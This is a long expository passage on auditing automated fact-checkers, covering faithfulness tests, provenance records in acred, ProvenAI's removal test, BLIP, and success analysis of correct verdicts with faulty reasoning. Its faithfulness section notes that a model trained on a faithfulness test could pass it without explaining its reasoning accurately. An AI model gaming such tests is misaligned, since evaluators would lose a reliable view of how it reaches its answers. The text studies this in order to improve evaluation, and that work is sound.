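For fact-checking, Deng and colleagues' REAL method trains the verdict to depend on the evidence. The method requires training examples with all the evidence removed, so they first had three language models search for evidence the annotators had overlooked, and counted a sentence as evidence if most of the models selected it. Khan and Bhuyan suggest a similar approach for citations, with a penalty whenever a citation follows planted words, but they haven't tried it.

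### The objection that every test is a proxy

The planting test assumes that an irrelevant addition doesn't change how the model finds its answer. The insertion test assumes that the inserted word itself caused the change. A model could pass either test without accurately explaining how it reached its answer, especially if it was trained on that test.

Agreement between tests would be some reassurance, but the tests agree only to a limited extent. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one test of their written reasoning and then measured them on others. Four of the tests alter the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols or paraphrasing it. A faithful model should keep its answer after a paraphrase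 and tend to change it after the other alterations.

Training on one of these four tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, when chance would give about half. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it makes a model more sensitive to any change in wording. Results were more consistent when the training used a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes, which improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues stress that no test is a gold standard, so even these results don't establish which test is most accurate.

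*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) takes the objection further. Sun and colleagues describe it as arguing that such tests often disagree about the same reasoning and are better understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem either. Van Dort and Heuss can identify components that affect citations, but they acknowledge that their method doesn't trace the connections between those components.

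The objection is a good reason for evaluators to name the test whenever they report a result as "faithfulness". It is less damaging to narrower conclusions, which don't require a complete account of how the model works and are often what a fact-checking organisation needs. If an evaluator deletes every sentence that a system cited and the verdict stays the same, the system didn't need those sentences to reach it. If adding one word reverses a verdict and the explanation never mentions that word, the explanation has left out something that affected the verdict.

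## Tracing a verdict through its provenance record

Deleting a passage or planting a phrase can show that an explanation is flawed, but not which step of the system caused the flaw. Some systems store a *provenance record*, an account of the sources, components and intermediate results used to compute a verdict. A person can then trace the verdict back to its sources and check each step.

*Linked Credibility Reviews for Explainable Misinformation Detection* describes acred, a system that rates the credibility of sentences, tweets and news articles. The developers used acred's provenance records to find out why it made mistakes, so the system is a good test of what such records can reveal.

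### How acred reaches a verdict

acred consists of small programs, which its developers call bots. Each one produces *credibility reviews*, which have four parts:

⟨d, r, c, p⟩

Here d is the data item under review, such as a sentence, a tweet or a website. The rating r runs from −1 (not credible) to 1 (credible), and the confidence c runs from 0 to 1. The provenance p identifies who or what wrote the review and which sources or other reviews it used. Those reviews have their own provenance, so a reader can trace a verdict through several layers to a human-curated source.

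Two **lookup components** retrieve these curated sources. One searches a database of about 45,000 claims that fact-checkers have reviewed. Each fact-checker uses its own scale, so handwritten rules convert labels such as "inaccurate" into a rating and a confidence. The other component retrieves a website's reputation from services such as NewsGuard.

**Linking components** extend these ratings to new sentences. One takes 40,000 sentences from news sites and gives each sentence its site's rating, with lower confidence. The other compares a new sentence with sentences that already have reviews. A neural network finds the most similar ones, but such networks often treat a sentence and its negation as similar, so a second network classifies the *stance* between the new sentence and a similar one as "agree", "disagree", "discuss" or "unrelated".

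**Decomposing components** split an article or tweet into parts, such as its sentences and the pages it links to. They request a review of each part and combine the results.

Suppose a new sentence i matches a sentence j that has a rating rⱼ and a confidence cⱼ. The new sentence then receives

rᵢ = rⱼ × polarity

cᵢ = cⱼ × revised similarity

The polarity is −1 if the two sentences disagree, which reverses the rating, and 1 otherwise. The revised similarity is the network's similarity score adjusted for stance. This adjustment may lower the score if the stance is "discuss" or "unrelated". Because an unrelated sentence has a polarity of 1, it passes on its full rating, and only low confidence can stop that rating from deciding the verdict.

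If a sentence has several matches, acred keeps the review with the highest confidence. For a whole article or tweet, it keeps the review with the lowest rating. This is reasonable for a system that looks for misinformation, since one false sentence can make an article misleading. But one bad link can also give an accurate article a low rating. If each sentence independently had a 1% chance of such a link, an article of 50 sentences would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

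Finally, acred converts the rating and confidence into a label. For one set of tweets, Denaux and Gomez-Perez used "not verifiable" whenever the confidence was 0.7 or lower. At higher confidence, a rating below −0.5 meant "not credible" and a rating of at least 0.5 meant "credible", with three labels in between.

Each component also has templates that turn its step into text. A typical explanation says that a sentence "seems not credible as it agrees with" another sentence, quotes that sentence, and names the fact-checker that rated it false. The templates are filled in from the steps acred carried out, so the explanation is faithful to those steps even when they make no sense. In one of the paper's examples, acred linked a presidential debate question about whether the country could reduce its dependence on foreign oil to a fact-check of a claim about drilling. Anyone who reads the explanation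 can see the mistake, because a question can't be false.

### A correct label from an unrelated fact-check

An invented example shows how these rules can produce a correct label for a bad reason. Suppose acred has to rate the sentence "The director of the film *Legend* is English." Its database has nothing about *Legend*, but it does contain a fact-check of "The director of the film *Skyfall* is American." That claim is false, since Sam Mendes is English. The two sentences have nearly the same wording, so the search returns the fact-check as the best match. The record would contain these steps:

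| Step | Stored result |
|---|---|
| Lookup | The *Skyfall* claim has a rating of −0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 |
| Comparison | The stance is "unrelated", and the revised similarity is 0.8 |
| Link | The rating is −0.9 × 1 = −0.9, and the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Label | The rating is below −0.5 and the confidence is above 0.7, so the label is "not credible" |

The label is right because Brian Helgeland, the director of *Legend*, is American, but the explanation relies on the nationality of the director of *Skyfall*, which has no bearing on *Legend*. The verdict would still count as correct in an accuracy score, which measures only the label.

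The second row shows that acred classified the two sentences as unrelated but still used one to judge the other. A developer could write a short program to find every verdict that depends on an "unrelated" link, including correct verdicts. If the stance detector had wrongly returned "agree", the program would miss the case and a person would have to compare the two sentences, which is still easy because the record contains both.

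One remedy is to lower the confidence of unrelated links. With a similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the confidence would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the label would be "not verifiable". This label better reflects the evidence acred has about the director of *Legend*, but an accuracy score would now count it as an error, so fixing the bad link may lower measured accuracy.

Lowering only the confidence could also cause a new problem, because the rule for articles and tweets, as the paper defines it, compares ratings and ignores confidence. A weak link rated −0.9 could displace a well-supported review rated −0.6, and the whole tweet would become "not verifiable".

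### Tracing the errors

Denaux and Gomez-Perez used the explanations and records to study acred's errors on FakeNewsNet, a collection of news articles. They included only the 420 fake and 528 real articles in the part based on PolitiFact's fact-checks.

By far the largest group of errors consisted of 264 real articles, half of all the real ones, to which acred had given ratings below −0.5. The researchers picked 26 of these at random and traced each rating back through the record. In 13 cases, the stance detector had returned "agree" or "discuss" for two unrelated sentences, often on closely related topics but about different people or events. In another 7 cases, the detector had correctly returned "unrelated", but the link's confidence was still high enough to pass the threshold, as in the *Skyfall* example. Faulty or overconfident links thus accounted for 20 of the 26 errors, or 77%. With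 such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 58% to 89%.

This was surprising because the stance detector was 92% accurate on its own test set. Denaux and Gomez-Perez attribute the difference to some stances being much rarer than others in that test set, so errors on the rare ones barely affect overall accuracy. Another likely reason is that acred uses the detector only on sentences its search has already found similar. Unrelated sentences that look alike are probably much harder to classify than ordinary unrelated ones.

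The record also helped explain the opposite error, where acred rated 29 fake articles as highly credible. In 16 of these cases, acred had matched a sentence from Snopes, but its claim database lacked the corresponding fact-check. Fact-checking sites quote false claims to refute them, so the false sentences probably inherited Snopes's good reputation. In 7 more cases, acred had matched an unrelated sentence and relied too heavily on the reputation of the website where it appeared.

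Some of acred's apparent errors came from bad input. Its confidence was too low for a verdict on 41 fake articles. For 30 of these, low confidence was appropriate because the software that collected the articles had saved a privacy notice or a "site for sale" page instead of the text.

### What changed in acred+

The analysis led to a modified version, acred+, which lowers the rating and confidence of an article when the only evidence is a website's reputation. It does the same for links between sentences when the stance is "unrelated" or "discuss".

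On FakeNewsNet, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 71.6%. The first figure is barely better than the 55.7% that a program would score by calling every article real. But Denaux and Gomez-Perez acknowledge that they used their analysis of these same articles to design the changes, so the improvement may not carry over to new articles.

A fairer test is clef18, a set of 139 claims from political debates and speeches, which they had not used for the error analysis. The possible labels were "true", "half-true" and "false". The competition that produced the dataset ranked systems by mean absolute error, which counts an answer as one step off if it is next to the correct label and two steps off if it reverses true and false. The published scores imply the following counts:

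| | acred | acred+ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 53 |
| One step off | 53 | 82 |
| True and false reversed | 21 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 46.8% | 38.1% |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

acred+ almost stopped confusing true claims with false ones, but it also got fewer claims exactly right. On this dataset, the label depended only on the rating, and any rating between −0.75 and 0.75 meant "half-true". By making ratings less extreme, acred+ probably moved many claims into that middle category, where an answer can never be more than one step off.

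Some of the correct answers it lost may have been lucky, like the one about *Legend*, while others may have been well reasoned, and the scores don't distinguish between them. The lower mean error isn't a reliable gain either. On the dataset's separate training claims, which neither version had used for training, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2% and the mean error rose from 0.63 to 0.66.

Most of the test datasets come directly or indirectly from fact-checks, as does acred's claim database, so acred may already have had the answers to some test claims. Denaux, Mensio and colleagues discuss this problem in *Weaving a Semantic Web of Credibility Reviews for Explainable Misinformation Detection* (2021). Denaux and Gomez-Perez looked for exact matches by hand and estimated that they made up a low single-digit percentage of cases.

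They also looked at some of acred's correct verdicts and found cases where "we predicted the label correctly, but the explanation itself is incorrect". This tended to happen when acred had matched a sentence that it classified as unrelated. They gave no rate because they had inspected the correct verdicts only cursorily, and estimating one would require a systematic sample. In a talk that November presenting *Towards Crowdsourcing Tasks for Accurate Misinformation Detection*, Denaux, Merenda and Gómez-Pérez (2020) still listed the number of such cases as an open question.

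### Recorded use and actual influence

A provenance record lists what a system used, but not everything a system uses affects its result. *PROV-DM*, W3C's 2013 standard for describing provenance on the web, gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. The standard therefore treats recorded use as necessary but not sufficient for derivation. It doesn't specify how to establish that something used also influenced the result.

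acred's records contain a lot of unused paint. The paper that accompanied the November talk, by Denaux and colleagues, follows a tweet that accused China of taking vast amounts of money from the United States. acred labelled it "credible", mainly because a similar sentence appeared on a website with a good reputation, and most users who rated the label disagreed with it. The record contained 36 smaller reviews, but only 7 of them contributed to the label. acred had considered the others and discarded them.

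Denaux and colleagues propose marking each link in the record as "kept" or "discarded". This works well for acred because acred combines reviews with simple rules. If it keeps only the most confident of five reviews, anyone can verify that the other four did not affect the result. Even a kept review may not have been necessary, though. If acred had not found the fact-check about *Skyfall*, the next-best match might have produced the same label.

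The record shows much less about what happens inside each neural network. It contains the stance detector's output, "agree", but not whether the detector compared the meaning of the sentences or reacted to a few shared words. To find out, an evaluator would have to alter the sentences and see whether the stance changes. A record can therefore show which component failed, as it did for most of the errors in acred's sample, but not why.

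A record can also be false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines records of decisions that assign a status, such as labelling a dataset item "accepted". Automatic checks can determine whether a record is complete and internally consistent, but a false record can pass all of them. Brandes adds that a record written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. acred has an advantage here because it creates its reviews while computing the verdict. A language model that lists its sources after answering provides much weaker evidence of what it did.

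### Testing influence with ProvenAI

*ProvenAI* combines a record of the retrieved and cited documents with a test of whether they mattered. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built it for question answering, not fact-checking. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives ten documents and cites up to two of them. ProvenAI then removes each document in turn, has the model answer again from the other nine, and measures the change:

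influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Both changes run from 0, if nothing differs, to 1, if the old and new versions have nothing in common. ProvenAI then gives each document one of four diagnostic verdicts, which concern the document and not the truth of the answer:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
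| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated" is a slightly misleading word here, since the document exists and the model did receive it. The label would apply if a fact-checker cited the passage about Brian Helgeland's citizenship but its output barely changed without that passage.

Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from two documents. The model answered 53.53% of them correctly. Its average score for citing the documents that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as supporting evidence was 71.55%, so it often cited the right documents even when its answer didn't match the reference. These averages don't show how often a correct answer came with the wrong citations. They also don't measure whether the cited documents influenced the answer, because the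 researchers switched off the removal test for this run. With ten documents, that test requires about eleven model runs per question instead of one.

The only published influence results come from one question, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. ProvenAI labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It labelled seven of the eight uncited documents "uncited influential" and the other "low influence".

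This result is weaker evidence of a gap between the citations and the real sources of the answer than it appears. The threshold is normally the median influence score for the question, so at least half the documents will count as influential however large or small the scores are. Here, the average score was 0.97 out of 1. With ten documents, every score must have been at least about 0.65 to produce that average. Removing the "hallucinated" citation must therefore have changed the output a great deal, though less than removing most of the others did.

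Scores this high on a yes-or-no question probably reflect changes in wording more than changes in the conclusion. ProvenAI compares the words of the two answers, so a complete rephrasing counts as strong influence even if the meaning is the same. In fact-checking, an evaluator could avoid this by recording whether the verdict changes.

The measure can also miss real influence. Suppose removing a document lowers the probability of the model's preferred word from 90% to 60%. The model still chooses that word, so the answer stays the same and the measured influence is zero. Faizan and Alharthi would prefer to compare the probabilities directly, but the software they used to run the model doesn't provide them. When two documents contain the same fact, both may appear to have no influence, because only one is removed at a time and the model can still use the other.

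### Finding evidence that reproduces the answer

Another approach is to record only evidence that is enough on its own to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) wrote *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* partly to help journalists who use language models to extract facts from police records. One of these documents is 35 pages long, and a journalist may have to read all of it to verify an officer's name.

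They call a selection of sentences *verifiable provenance* if the model gives an equivalent answer when it receives only those sentences:

L(P, Q) ≡ L(T, Q)

L is the language model, Q the question, T the full text and P the selected sentences. The selection is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences would change the answer.

Models aren't very good at making this selection themselves. Lin and colleagues gave three models a question, its answer and the numbered sentences of the source, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. They then asked the question again with only those sentences. Averaged over five datasets, the selected sentences reproduced the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. A system that creates its provenance record by asking the model would therefore often store evidence that isn't enough to reproduce the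 answer.

BLIP searches for a sufficient selection by first cutting the text down quickly, then removing sentences until it can't remove another without changing the answer. Every selection it returns reproduces the answer, because BLIP checks this first. Its cost is comparable to that of the original question, whereas starting from the full text and testing one sentence at a time would cost more than 100 times as much as the original question on one of the datasets.

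Reproducing an answer is a weaker test for a fact-checker because there are only a few possible verdicts, and a model that tends to answer "refuted" may do so for almost any passage. A model that has memorised Helgeland's nationality would also refute the claim about *Legend* if given only a passage about ticket sales. That passage would be verifiable provenance but not minimal, because the model would give the same verdict without it. The minimal selection would be empty, showing an evaluator that the model hadn't needed any evidence. Even a relevant, minimal selection shows only that those sentences are enough to produce the verdict, and the model may have relied on others when it had the full text.

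## Auditing correct verdicts and locating the faulty step

A provenance record lets developers trace any verdict back to its sources, but they usually trace only the incorrect verdicts. Estimating how often a system is right for the wrong reason, as acred sometimes was, requires sampling correct verdicts and inspecting the explanations behind them. This is a *success analysis*, the counterpart of error analysis.

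### What error analysis leaves out

RAV is a fact-checker made of three language-model agents. One writes questions about the claim without seeing the evidence, another answers them from the evidence, and the last chooses a label from the questions and answers. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, gave three annotators 180 claims that RAV had misclassified and asked them which step was at fault. The published percentages match these counts out of 105, the number of cases on which all three annotators agreed:

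| Source of the error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 | 14.29% |
| Answers | 25 | 23.81% |
| Choice of label | 3 | 2.86% |
| Insufficient evidence | 62 | 59.05% |

Shukla and colleagues conclude that the labelling agent reasons well if it receives good questions and answers. That may be true, but this sample can't establish it because it contains only faults that led to a wrong verdict. Two of the six datasets have only two labels, so a bad argument can easily lead to the right one. If the labelling agent had reasoned badly about 30 claims but still labelled 27 of them correctly, the table would look the same.

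In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) describe a system that checks claims containing text and images. An adapted version, InFact, won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. The researchers examined 119 wrong verdicts and named five causes, without giving a count for each. The most common was confusion between similar labels, such as "refuted" and "misleading". The others were missing evidence, reasoning mistakes, premature judgement and wrong reference labels.

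Premature judgement probably produces correct verdicts as well. One claim said that a photograph showed members of the Air Force Officers' Spouses' Club at a luncheon on 24 April. DEFAME found an article about a photograph of that event and answered "supported" without comparing the two pictures. They were different, so the verdict was wrong. If the claim had come with the genuine photograph, DEFAME could have skipped the same comparison and been right. About a third of the claims in VERITE, one of the two datasets, pair a picture with a true caption. Error analysis can show that DEFAME skips such comparisons, but not how many of its correct verdicts depend on skipping them.

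One of the correct verdicts that Braun and colleagues print as an example looks doubtful for a similar reason. The claim is that a picture shows a drunk man in a basket, and that bars in 1960s Istanbul employed "basket men" to carry such customers home. DEFAME answered "supported". Its evidence was a similar picture from a page of history memes and a location estimate that gave Turkey a probability of 26% and Albania 22%. According to its report, DEFAME could not confirm details about the people in the picture. Someone doing an error analysis would not examine this case, because the verdict matches the reference label.

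### How to run a success analysis

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the verdicts that match the reference label, and draw a random sample from each label separately.
2. Remove the system's name and its confidence score, which might influence the people coding the explanations.
3. Code the evidence, then the reasoning. Record whether the cited passages support the explanation's statements, and separately whether those statements justify the verdict.
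4. Have two people code every case independently, measure their agreement, and ask a third person to settle the differences.
5. Report the share of wrong reasons with an interval, overall and for each label.

Sampling by label matters because explanations for different labels fail in different ways. A coder checking a "refuted" verdict looks for a passage that contradicts the claim, but a "not enough information" verdict may have no passage to cite, so the coder has to judge whether the system searched properly.

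Coding the evidence and the reasoning separately, instead of giving a single mark of "bad explanation", shows the developer which one to repair. For example, a system might refute the claim about the director of *Legend*. If its reason is that Brian Helgeland has an Academy Award, and it cites a passage that mentions the award, the evidence passes but the reasoning fails. If its reason is his citizenship but it cites a passage about ticket sales, only the evidence fails.

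In their audit of health claims, Ghafoor and colleagues separated the codes further by scoring relevance to the claim and sufficiency for the verdict on separate three-point scales. A reason passed only if it got full marks on both. They also re-checked every component that had first failed the test of support. This reduces false rejections but leaves mistaken passes uncorrected, so it could only lower the failure rate.

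Coders who know that every verdict is correct may expect the reasons to be correct too. One precaution is to mix in some explanations with known faults. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) describes a study that did this with arguments. Three annotators each judged 72 arguments that a language model had accepted as valid, plus eight planted fallacies. Two annotators caught seven of the eight and the third caught six, which gives some idea of how many real faults they would miss.

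The coding sheet also needs an option for a doubtful reference label, because Braun and colleagues found mislabeled pictures in VERITE. A system that agreed with a wrong label would be marked correct.

An auditor can't tell by reading a sound explanation whether it affected the verdict, so they would also have to run a removal or planting test on the same sample.

### From a sample to a rate

Suppose a system gives the correct verdict on 800 of 1,000 claims, so its accuracy is 80%. Coders inspect a random sample of 100 correct verdicts and find that 12 have a wrong reason. The estimated rate is 12%, but another sample of 100 would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty:

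( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share, 0.12, n is the sample size, 100, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.1392 ± 0.0665) / 1.0384, or about 7% to 20%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar range here but fails when faults are rare. If the coders found no wrong reasons, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 3.7%.

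For the accuracy figure, this means:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons among correct verdicts | 12% | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, as a share of all claims | 9.6% | 5.6% to 15.8% |
| Correct verdicts with an acceptable reason, as a share of all claims | 70.4% | 64.2% to 74.4% |

Accuracy thus falls from 80% to about 70% when correct verdicts with faulty reasoning are excluded. The system fails on nearly 30% of claims, including the 20% where the verdict is wrong, and an error analysis that examines only wrong verdicts would miss about a third of those failures. Narrowing the first interval to about three percentage points either side would take a sample of roughly 450.

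These figures apply if each label's share of the sample matches its share of the correct verdicts. Auditors may prefer to sample each label equally, which makes the labels easier to compare, but then they have to weight the results. Suppose 700 of the 800 correct verdicts are "refuted" and 100 are "supported". The coders inspect 50 of each and find 2 wrong reasons among the "refuted" verdicts and 10 among the "supported" ones. The total is still 12 in 100, but the weighted overall rate is 0.875 × 4% + 0.125 × 20%, or 6%, which is half the unweighted rate.

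### How far coders agree

Raw agreement is misleading when most explanations are sound, because two coders who approved everything without reading it would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that, in the sample of 100, both coders approve 85 explanations, both reject 7, and they split on 8, with each coder rejecting 4 that the other approves. They agree on 92%. Each rejects 11 in total, so pₑ is 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.80, and kappa is only 0.59.

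*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* reports Gwet's AC1 instead, because kappa comes out low when one answer dominates. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and for the same 100 explanations it would be 0.90. An auditor who published only one figure could make the coding look mediocre with kappa or excellent with AC1.

Publishing the counts is more informative. Between them, the two coders rejected 15 explanations, but they agreed on rejecting only 7. If the third person upholds five of the eight disputed rejections, the total is 12. A more lenient person might have ended with 7 and a stricter one with 15. The Wilson interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it covers only sampling error.

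### Language models as coders

Language models can classify far more explanations than people can. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) includes a success analysis of this kind from another field, hardware design review, in which language models had to decide whether a design contained a bug. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections, without knowing which model had written them, and judged that 94% named the real defect. In one of the other cases, two of the models being tested correctly flagged a design with a faulty reset, but both attributed the bug to legal code and never mentioned the reset.

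The judges agreed on 93% of cases, with a kappa of 0.54, which implies chance would have produced agreement on about 85%. One judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the reviewers, so it presumably graded some of its own explanations. The judges' task was easier than auditing a fact-checker because they had simulation output showing how the design failed, whereas a false claim may have several good refutations.

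Weaker reviewers owed many of their correct detections to rejecting almost every design, much like a fact-checker that always answers "refuted".

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) uses DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 as judges to score explanations separately from verdicts, partly to detect correct verdicts with poor reasoning. When Shah altered details in the most relevant sentences of the evidence, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on English claims fell from 80% to 17%, but the judges' scores fell more slowly. Shah concludes that automatic judges underestimate the damage.

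Two features of the set-up could also explain the result. The total score combined five scales, three of them for political, sociocultural and linguistic bias, and the political and sociocultural scores barely changed. The judges also assessed only how well the model used the evidence it had. A model that relies on an altered date may reason without error to a wrong verdict, in which case a high score is appropriate. In any case, an average over both right and wrong verdicts doesn't give the rate of wrong reasons among the right ones.

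A language model may be more useful for drafting the categories than for applying them. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a study of correct answers with flawed reasoning in mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed 680 solutions to 170 problems and drafted a list of ways bad reasoning can reach the right answer. People then classified the solutions, using "Other" for anything the list didn't cover, and the researchers revised the list before counting.

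### Following the evidence from store to verdict

Even a careful reading of explanations may not reveal which component to repair. An irrelevant citation could mean that the search missed the right passage, or that the model had the right passage and ignored it. Pavlíček and colleagues separate these possibilities by following the annotated evidence through the system:

1. The **store** contains everything the system can search.
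2. The **candidate pool** contains the passages that the search returns, normally up to 40.
3. The **packet** contains the passages that the judge reads, at most eight. The judge is a language model.
4. The judge gives a **verdict**, marks which way each passage points, and writes a justification.
5. **Validation rules** accept the verdict or replace it with "not enough information".

At each point before the verdict, they check whether the evidence is complete:

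Cᵢ = 1 if at least one full evidence set for claim i is present, otherwise 0

This resembles the evidence term in the FEVER score, but computing it at several points shows where the evidence disappeared.

They ran the system on 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose authors wrote claims to fool fact-checkers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The judge was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. In the easy condition, the stores contained only evidence that annotators had selected. In the hard condition, the system had to search all of Wikipedia, or tens of millions of passages from archived web pages. These are the errors of the basic version, which searches once, on the 228 claims with annotated evidence:

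| What happened to the evidence | Easy condition | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not in the candidate pool | 0 | 28 |
| In the pool but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Complete in the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

In the easy condition, the judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims, so a better search could have corrected almost no errors. Versions that searched repeatedly made two to nine times as many model calls but were not consistently more accurate. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because for AVeriTeC the easy condition counts annotators' answers and the hard one counts cited web pages.

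The 56 errors despite complete evidence seem to conflict with the results for RAV. Its annotators blamed insufficient evidence for 59% of errors, even though RAV had also received the evidence supplied with its datasets. Much of the difference may come from who decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues assume that a complete set of annotated evidence is enough to decide the claim. In one case, their judge had evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film but did not conclude that it isn't a horror film. They count this as a wrong verdict on complete evidence, but RAV's annotators might reasonably have called the evidence insufficient.

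In 15 of the 56 errors, the judge itself had left the claim undecided. In four of the 15, it identified the claim's source as satirical or fabricated but didn't treat that as a refutation. In another four, it didn't take a further step, such as calculating a percentage from two stated counts. Claude, another language model, proposed these finer categories after inspecting the cases. Unlike the categories in the mathematics study, they were not independently validated. The division between the judge's undecided replies and the rules' interventions is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

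The published counts also permit a small success analysis of "not enough information". In the easy condition, the system gave this label correctly for 49 of the 65 Wikipedia claims that have it. But for 39 of the 65, the store contained nothing on the subject, and the system got 38 of those right. It was right on only 11 of the 26 where the store held evidence for a related claim. With all of Wikipedia available, it was right on 14 of the 65. Most of its early successes therefore came from having nothing relevant to read, and they say little about whether it can recognise relevant but insufficient evidence. (Some of the later "errors" may be good verdicts on claims with doubtful labels, since nobody checked their evidence.)

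### Sound reasoning with the opposite label

In the Labor Day case, the judge's reasoning refuted the claim that the holiday cannot honour workers, but its verdict field read "supported". Pavlíček and colleagues found five such contradictions among the claims that the system wrongly labelled "not enough information". In all five, the judge entered "supported" when the correct label was "refuted". Two of the claims contain a negation, which may have confused the judge about whether "supported" applied to the claim or to the fact that the claim denies.

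The validation rules caught all five but could only withhold the verdict. Deriving the label from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the correct answer every time.

That repair is less reliable for other models. When ten judges read identical packets, the repair would have been right in all 14 contradictions from the three Qwen models, but in only 5 of the 13 from five others. Developers should therefore test it on their own model before adopting it.

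### The price of validation

The validation rules are meant to stop the system from giving a verdict it can't tie to a passage. In the easy condition, they changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". A change is harmful if it removes a correct verdict, beneficial if it produces one, and neutral if the verdict was wrong before and after.

| Rule | Changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
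| At least one passage must point the same way as the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| If the claim reports a statement, the passages must establish who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| The verdict must be "conflicting evidence" if passages point both ways, and only then | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| For "supported", the evidence must cover the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
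| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Most of the harm was on AVeriTeC, where accuracy dropped from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that always answering "refuted" would have scored on the same claims.

The rule about reported statements did the most damage because words such as "said" and "declared" trigger it. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County had been declared as of 11 March 2020. The judge refuted it from a passage stating that the county had no confirmed cases on that date, but the rule withheld the verdict because of the word "declared". Another claim, that 35% of revenue "goes to states", triggered the rule because it treated "states" as a verb.

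The correct verdicts lost in the ten harmful changes don't look like lucky guesses, whose removal might have been worth some loss of accuracy. The judge had complete evidence in all ten cases. In two of them, it had correctly combined two passages, but the rule overturned the verdict because neither passage was enough alone.

The five beneficial changes deserve just as much scrutiny. In each, the final label is correct because a rule replaced the judge's verdict, so the judge presumably wrote its justification for a different verdict. These cases count as successes in an accuracy score, but a reader could receive a correct "not enough information" label with an argument for another label.

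Another system's rules might do more or less harm. Across the ten judges, the rules made 57 harmful and 22 beneficial changes, and the net effect per judge ranged from 4 correct verdicts gained to 15 lost. That comparison didn't include the rule about reported statements. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict before and after validation, because otherwise errors caused by a faulty rule look like overcaution by the judge.

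The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, and had read its errors on many of them when writing earlier rules that are now switched off. The main results may therefore differ on new claims. They also come from one small model. On 714 new Wikipedia claims in the hard condition, accuracy was 63% for FEVER and 52% for FEVER 2.0, close to the original 62% and 57%. But the researchers report no audit of the validation rules on new claims.

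### Correct verdicts without the cited pages

In the hard condition, the basic version was right on 36 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, but there were only six claims for which the judge received passages from every page the annotators had cited. So it reached at least 30 of the 36 correct verdicts without passages from all the cited pages. For 23 of the 36, at least one cited page wasn't in the store. A version that planned its own searches was right on 42 claims, and its judge received passages from every cited page for only four.

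The 30 are not necessarily right for the wrong reason, because another page may contain the same fact, and a claim with several cited pages may need only one of them. A passage from the right page doesn't establish that the reason was right either, since it may not be the passage that settles the claim.

Still, some of the 30 verdicts could be guesses or facts remembered from training. Two-thirds of these claims are false, so a judge that tends to answer "refuted" will often be right without good evidence. Someone would have to read the packets to find out, and these 30 would be an obvious place to start a success analysis.

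### Verdicts that change on identical requests

Pavlíček and colleagues configured the judge to give the same answer to the same input, then ran the basic version twice. In the easy condition, all 293 requests to the judge were identical, but 20 verdicts changed. Seven correct verdicts became wrong and four wrong ones became correct, so the total correct fell only from 215 to 212. In the hard condition, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed, but the total correct rose only from 151 to 152. Comparing only the accuracy of the two runs would have hidden nearly all of these changes.

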